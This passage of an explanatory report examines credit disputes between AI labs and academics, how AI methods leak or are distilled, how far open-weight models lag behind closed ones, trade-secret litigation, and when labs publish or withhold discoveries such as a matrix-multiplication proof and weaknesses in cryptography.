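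Anthropic also offered evidence to support its denial. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use transcripts of the agents' sessions to show that Claude noticed the repeats while reading the DNA directly. They trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more plausible that Claude could have spotted the pattern without having seen it before. However, the transcripts cannot rule out an influence from training, because they only cover what happened afterwards.

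Mestre's suggestion about human direction also has some support. The report describes a first phase without human intervention and a second in which, Bot Mutiny notes, "the authors directed the analysis". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. But according to the report, the agents had already flagged the system in the first phase, so human direction in the second would not explain how the agents found it.

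### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

Outsiders can often check whether a discovery is correct without knowing where it came from. In July 2026 Alpöge announced on Twitter that he had used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a set of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Hammersley (2026) describes in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* how Alpöge posted links that let anyone repeat the calculation. Alpöge's formulas meet the conjecture's conditions but turn both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) into (−1/4, 0, 0), so they cannot be reversed. Other mathematicians confirmed the result within a day.

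Such a calculation cannot show how Alpöge or Claude came to try those formulas. Tracing an idea requires the lab's internal records, which would differ depending on how the idea travelled.

| How the idea could have reached the lab | OpenAI's answer on Navier–Stokes | Anthropic's answer on the enzymes | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trained its model on the outsider's chats | Recent prompts could not have influenced the model | It did not train Claude on user transcripts | A full list of the training data, with dates |
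| Staff read the outsider's work | It had not seen the work | Its biology team cannot read user transcripts | A log of who opened user accounts |
| Staff heard about the work and steered the agents | It had no ties to other research | Its scientists gave only high-level direction | The first instructions to the agents, and messages between staff |

The companies have reasons to keep these records private. A list of training data could help rivals and people who want to sue, and a log of user accounts contains other customers' information. An innocent lab may be unable to clear itself without giving away something valuable. It also has to rule out every possible route, while an accuser needs evidence of only one.

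How much a resemblance proves depends on how likely it was to arise by chance:

odds of copying after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if copied ÷ chance of a match if independent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 10% chance that a lab copied an idea, and that copying would certainly produce a matching result. A match raises the probability of copying to only 18% if an independent team would reach the same result half the time, but to 85% if it would do so 2% of the time.

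For the enzymes, some evidence supports the first case. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a somewhat similar one. But outsiders cannot yet tell how closely Mestre's drafts match Anthropic's report because the drafts are unpublished, so the academic's secrecy causes the same problem here as the company's.

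### Whether academics will share less

Mestre responded by giving up Claude altogether, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Voss reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter accusing AI labs of putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the passing on of mathematical understanding. The letter shows that people outside the two disputes also worry about credit, but it is not evidence that the signatories now share less.

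Older research gives some reason to expect that others will. In VoxEU's data-sharing example, scientists cooperate only when they expect to deal with each other again. A professor who mentions an idea to a friend at a lab may expect a favour in return, but someone who types it into a chatbot has no such relationship with the company. The TopCoder contest, in which early disclosure reduced effort, is weaker evidence because participants could not choose whether to share. These disputes cannot have caused the fall in joint papers between companies and universities, which began years earlier.

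Fear of losing credit could also lead academics to publish sooner. If there is a 1% chance each month that someone else will announce a team's unpublished discovery, the chance over a year is about 11%. If AI agents raise the monthly risk to 5%, the yearly risk becomes about 46%. Teams facing that risk might stop discussing drafts privately but post them publicly much earlier. That would help most outsiders but leave less time to check the work.

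A survey could separate these effects by asking researchers how often they discussed unfinished work with lab staff, how often they put it into a company's chatbot, and how long they waited before posting it. Comparing mathematicians and biologists with researchers in fields without such disputes would help show whether the disputes caused any change.

### Proving who had an idea first

Researchers can prove that they had an idea by a certain date without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled string of letters and gave the solution two years later. The modern equivalent uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code. A researcher computes the code for a draft, posts the code somewhere public that records the date, and keeps the draft private. In a later dispute, the researcher releases the draft and anyone can compute its code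 again. If the codes match, the draft existed on that date, because with a sound hash function it is practically impossible to write a different document with the same code.

A dated deposit would have helped Mestre show what his team knew about the repeats and when. It would not have shown that Anthropic had used the work, and it might not have brought much credit, since science usually rewards whoever publishes first. Someone could also abuse the method by depositing a hundred guesses and later revealing only the correct one, so a deposit service would need to show how many files each person had submitted. Mestre's old conversations with Claude may contain dated drafts too, but Anthropic runs the system that stores them.

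An independent log would be more useful for the lab's side. The lab would record the agents' instructions and sessions, the contents of its training data and every time staff opened a user's account. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would change every later hash. An outside organisation would hold copies of the hashes. If a dispute arose, an examiner acceptable to both sides could read the relevant entries and publish only the conclusion.

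In the Navier–Stokes case, the examiner would probably begin with the first instructions to OpenAI's agents. If nobody had suggested the method and the agents had tried many others first, the charge that staff steered them would look much weaker. If the instructions named the method, staff would have to explain where they got it. Logs would not capture informal conversations between researchers, though, and the examiner would need enough access to check that the lab had not run other agents without logging them. Embedded evaluators could make these checks, but readers would trust their findings only if the company could not edit them.

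Anthropic could also rerun its enzyme search with an older Claude model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared the relevant work. If the older model flagged the same system, that would show the team's chats were not necessary for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because older models are generally less capable and might miss the pattern for that reason alone.

Companies and outside researchers can prevent some disputes over publication by signing a contract before the researcher sees anything confidential. The contract could list which kinds of detail the company may remove, give the company a month to object, and send disagreements to a third party. It could also let the researcher state whether the cuts affected the conclusions, which is more informative than saying the cuts were large. For joint research, it could settle who may publish first and what happens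 if the company's own staff or agents reach the same result.

Such contracts are practical for an evaluator or a university that negotiates with a lab. They are much less useful to an academic who uses a chatbot to tidy up a draft, because that person has accepted the standard terms and has no say over what the company logs. The simplest protection is to deposit a dated copy of the draft before pasting it into the chatbot.

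## How long AI methods stay secret

The value of a secret method depends on how long its owner has exclusive use of it. In the earlier invented example, the firm lost much less by publishing promptly when rivals would soon have found the method anyway. Nobody has directly measured how long frontier AI methods stay exclusive, because a lab rarely announces that it has worked out a competitor's secret. Most estimates instead measure how soon a competitor releases a model that performs as well.

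### How methods get out

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways for knowledge to leave a frontier lab: researchers gossip, researchers change employers, and outsiders reconstruct a method from public information. Rivals can also train on a model's answers (distillation), steal files or make the same discovery themselves.

What a rival learns depends on how it gets the information. An engineer who changes jobs may remember why a method works but not every setting, while stolen files contain the settings but may not explain why the method works. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing how the lab produced them.

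Gossip may reveal only that a result exists. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that AI labs were holding back at least one major result in cryptography. Ten days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed it. Aaronson had been much less sure what the result was, and worried that details had been garbled in the retelling. Nobody could have rebuilt an attack from the rumour, but other researchers did learn from it that there was something to find.

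A product shows everyone that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, others put real effort into doing the same. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although few details of the system were public.

Labs also make the same discoveries separately. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which formulas are hard to compute, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different minimum sizes for the calculation, which is some evidence that neither lab copied the other. The shared date is less of a coincidence than it looks, because a lab with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it once a competitor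 publishes.

Because a method can leak by many routes, closing one may not keep it secret much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five independent routes has a 5% chance of leaking a method in any month. The method then has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of staying secret through a given month, and stays secret for 4.4 months on average. Closing one route completely, for example by banning papers, raises that average only to 5.4 months.

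### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Users saw only a summary of o1's working, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text.

Rivals could still learn a good deal from OpenAI's announcement of o1. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each question. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, in which the model tried an approach, found a mistake and started again.

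Competitors therefore knew which family of methods to try and that spending more on it would probably improve results. They did not know what OpenAI rewarded the model for, which problems it used in training, or whether the model searched through many possible answers. Two popular guesses were step-by-step scoring and a search method, both of which DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1. It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper on how DeepSeek had trained it.

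The paper's most surprising result came from R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to its existing base model without first showing it any examples of reasoning. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had laid out its work in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

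The training procedure, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer gets a score of

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where r is the answer's own reward. If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely. The comparison within the group replaces a second large model that earlier procedures needed to judge how well the first was doing.

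R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning, and the finished model scored 79.8% on AIME.

When OpenAI showed with o1 that the approach was worth scaling up, DeepSeek already had a strong base model and a suitable training procedure, GRPO, which it had published seven months earlier, in February 2024. A lab without them would have needed longer. The newsletter Interconnects describes DeepSeek as a lab that was "extremely quick to pivot" and beat many American companies to a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and that o1 took perhaps ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

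### The dispute about distillation

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in the *Nature* version of its paper that it had not deliberately trained on them, but it acknowledged that the web pages used for its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek could have used some of OpenAI's outputs and still have worked out R1's reasoning method for itself. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a rival that queried the model could collect only its final answers and summaries. R1-Zero was also trained by reinforcement learning with a program that checked its answers, not on another model's reasoning. However, its base model may already have learned useful patterns from AI-written text before the reinforcement learning began.

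DeepSeek's experiments show how well distillation can work when a model's full reasoning is available. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs. Epoch AI reports that the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, not far below R1, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1, while MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

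On this evidence, Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a lab reach similar broad performance with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models may also do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, and a lab that wants good reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning. In July 2026 Moonshot, another of the accused companies, released Kimi K3, which Interconnects called clearly the strongest open model so far. Interconnects argued that distillation had contributed little, if anything, to K3 and that Moonshot had mainly applied well-known methods well.

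### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

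Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. The scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average gap would be six months.

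Other tests give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes autumn 2026 estimates for hacking skills and for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports how open models did when AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, tested them on hacking tasks and simulated networks.

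| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities Index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, reported by The Decoder | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
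| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |

The gap's rise from three months to four is too small to show that greater secrecy has slowed open models, since the choice of statistical test alone can move the estimate by two months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed labs don't always release their best models.

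*How far behind are open models?* uses a simpler method. It sets thresholds five percentage points apart on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. This avoids combining unlike tests into one index, but it leaves out thresholds that no open model has reached yet, where the lag may be longest.

All these estimates measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A lab that wants to know how long its current lead will last needs a forecast, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* treats as a separate and less certain quantity. Forecasts can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot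 released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks were not all about hacking, so the release did not prove Amodei wrong.

### A performance gap is not the life of a secret

A competitor that doesn't know the leader's method can still catch up by finding a different one or spending more. It can also remain behind after learning the method. Epoch AI points out that a lab might still need three months to train a model with a new technique, even if it understood the technique on the day of its release. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so much of their lag behind Anthropic would probably remain even if all three companies published everything.

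The dates of release also hide when each lab had the method. If L is the life of the secret, measured from when the first lab had a working method, then

L = G + H − B

where G is the gap between the two releases, H is how long the first lab held the method before its own release, and B is how long the second lab took to build and release its model after learning the method. Suppose the gap is four months and the second lab needed three months to build. If the first lab had released its model a month after developing the method, the secret lasted two months. If it had waited six months, the secret lasted seven.

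Companies that release open weights often keep their training methods secret too. When they do publish their methods, a closed lab with more computing power may gain a lot.

### What trade secret suits protect

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok chatbot shortly after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI won an order temporarily barring Li from generative AI work at OpenAI. In September it also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to obtain source code and xAI's techniques for building data centres quickly. Research papers would not normally contain much of what xAI wanted to protect.

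Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already revised its complaint once but still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge did not allow another revision.

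The decision shows how hard it is to hold the new employer responsible, though it did not settle whether Li took anything. If OpenAI had used xAI's secrets, the best evidence would be in OpenAI's code and internal messages, and a company can usually demand such records only after its complaint has survived this early stage. One lab's secrecy can therefore make it harder for another lab to protect its own trade secrets in court.

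An engineer who remembers that a method failed at large scale can steer a new team away from it without leaving the trace that a download would. Trade secret law can cover remembered information too, but the owner will struggle to prove that anyone used it. California courts don't enforce non-competes, so labs there have few other ways to delay this transfer. A trade secret suit can't succeed against a rival that worked the method out from a product, as DeepSeek seems largely to have done with o1.

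### A published method: faster matrix multiplication

OpenAI's full publication of a mathematical method in October 2026 gives some idea of how fast others can use a result that isn't kept secret. The method was for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. The textbook way to multiply two n by n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Researchers spent decades lowering the exponent and had reached about 2.371 by 2024. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a proof on 2 October that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable.

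OpenAI's proof was only 13 pages long and showed that fast methods exist without constructing an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's October papers for reusable mathematical tools, quotes the caveat that the proof gave "no competitive finite matrix size".

Outsiders supplied the missing pieces within four weeks. On 22 October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) gave their own version of the proof in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They extended OpenAI's result from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. They also proved that no combination of the proof's ingredients can improve on 9/4, which saves other researchers from trying, much as a record of failed experiments would.

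Five days later came Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and on 30 October Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, which also gave an explicit algorithm. Pass started from a step in OpenAI's proof that obtains three polynomial products from one larger product. Pass generalised it so that c multiplications yield c + 2 products (one of them partial), at the price of making the polynomials slightly longer. Repeating this many times gives an exponent as close as desired to

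(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

OpenAI gave up very little by publishing. Pass calls even the explicit algorithm "galactic", meaning it would save time only on matrices far too large for anyone to use. In return, OpenAI's result gained independent confirmation, a wider scope and a working algorithm. In a follow-up paper of 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can beat 9/4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that the paper also solved another old problem, which OpenAI had missed.

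This is close to the best case for open publication. A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, and checking requires no computing cluster. OpenAI was less open about how its AI found the proofs. The October release covered 372 problems, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that it included prompts and condensed summaries of the AI's attempts for only ten. The release would not let mathematicians rebuild the system that proved the theorem, though they could rebuild the theorem itself within weeks.

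### Withholding a discovery for safety

Two months later, in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the affected systems, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

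Neither company has an obvious way to make money from this secret. The secrecy is meant to give people time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that the companies say do not share the weaknesses. It will succeed only if it lasts until the switch is complete. Both companies had expected switching their own systems to take several years, and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. AISI similarly describes the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

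The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The companies cited her point that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Two labs found the same weaknesses separately, which supports her view. If open models match the skill of closed ones after six or seven months, as the October hacking estimate suggests, others might find the weaknesses by the middle of 2027. This date is very rough, because the lag may be longer for unreleased models like the ones that found the weaknesses, and because hacking and cryptographic mathematics require different skills.

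The announcement probably reduced how long the secret would last, because it confirmed that there was something to find and that it was not in the post-quantum standards. But a completely secret warning could not have persuaded the public to hurry.

According to the statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from using the new methods to test the replacements, so they have to rely on the companies' assurance that the replacements are safe. An embargo that ended once the most important systems had switched would limit how long they had to do so. The companies did not say whether they plan one.

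### When the lead is worth having

Even secrets that last only a few months can sustain a permanent lead if a lab keeps finding new ones. On average,

methods held exclusively = new methods per year × life of each in years

A lab that develops four important methods a year and keeps each secret for six months is always about two methods ahead. This may be why frontier labs guard techniques they expect others to learn, and it is consistent with their lead staying at a few months since 2023. But an advantage in computing power would produce the same steady lead.

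Secrecy is most useful for details that rivals can find only through expensive training runs, such as how to choose data. To benefit, a lab must also be able to use the method straight away, because a six-month lead is worth little if the product takes nine months to build.

A company gains less from keeping a method secret once a competitor has it. DeepSeek published a working method for building a reasoning model in January 2025, so hiding the general approach behind o1 no longer kept it from OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI may still have had valuable details to protect. But outsiders could build on DeepSeek's method, and DeepSeek was better placed to receive their corrections and credit.
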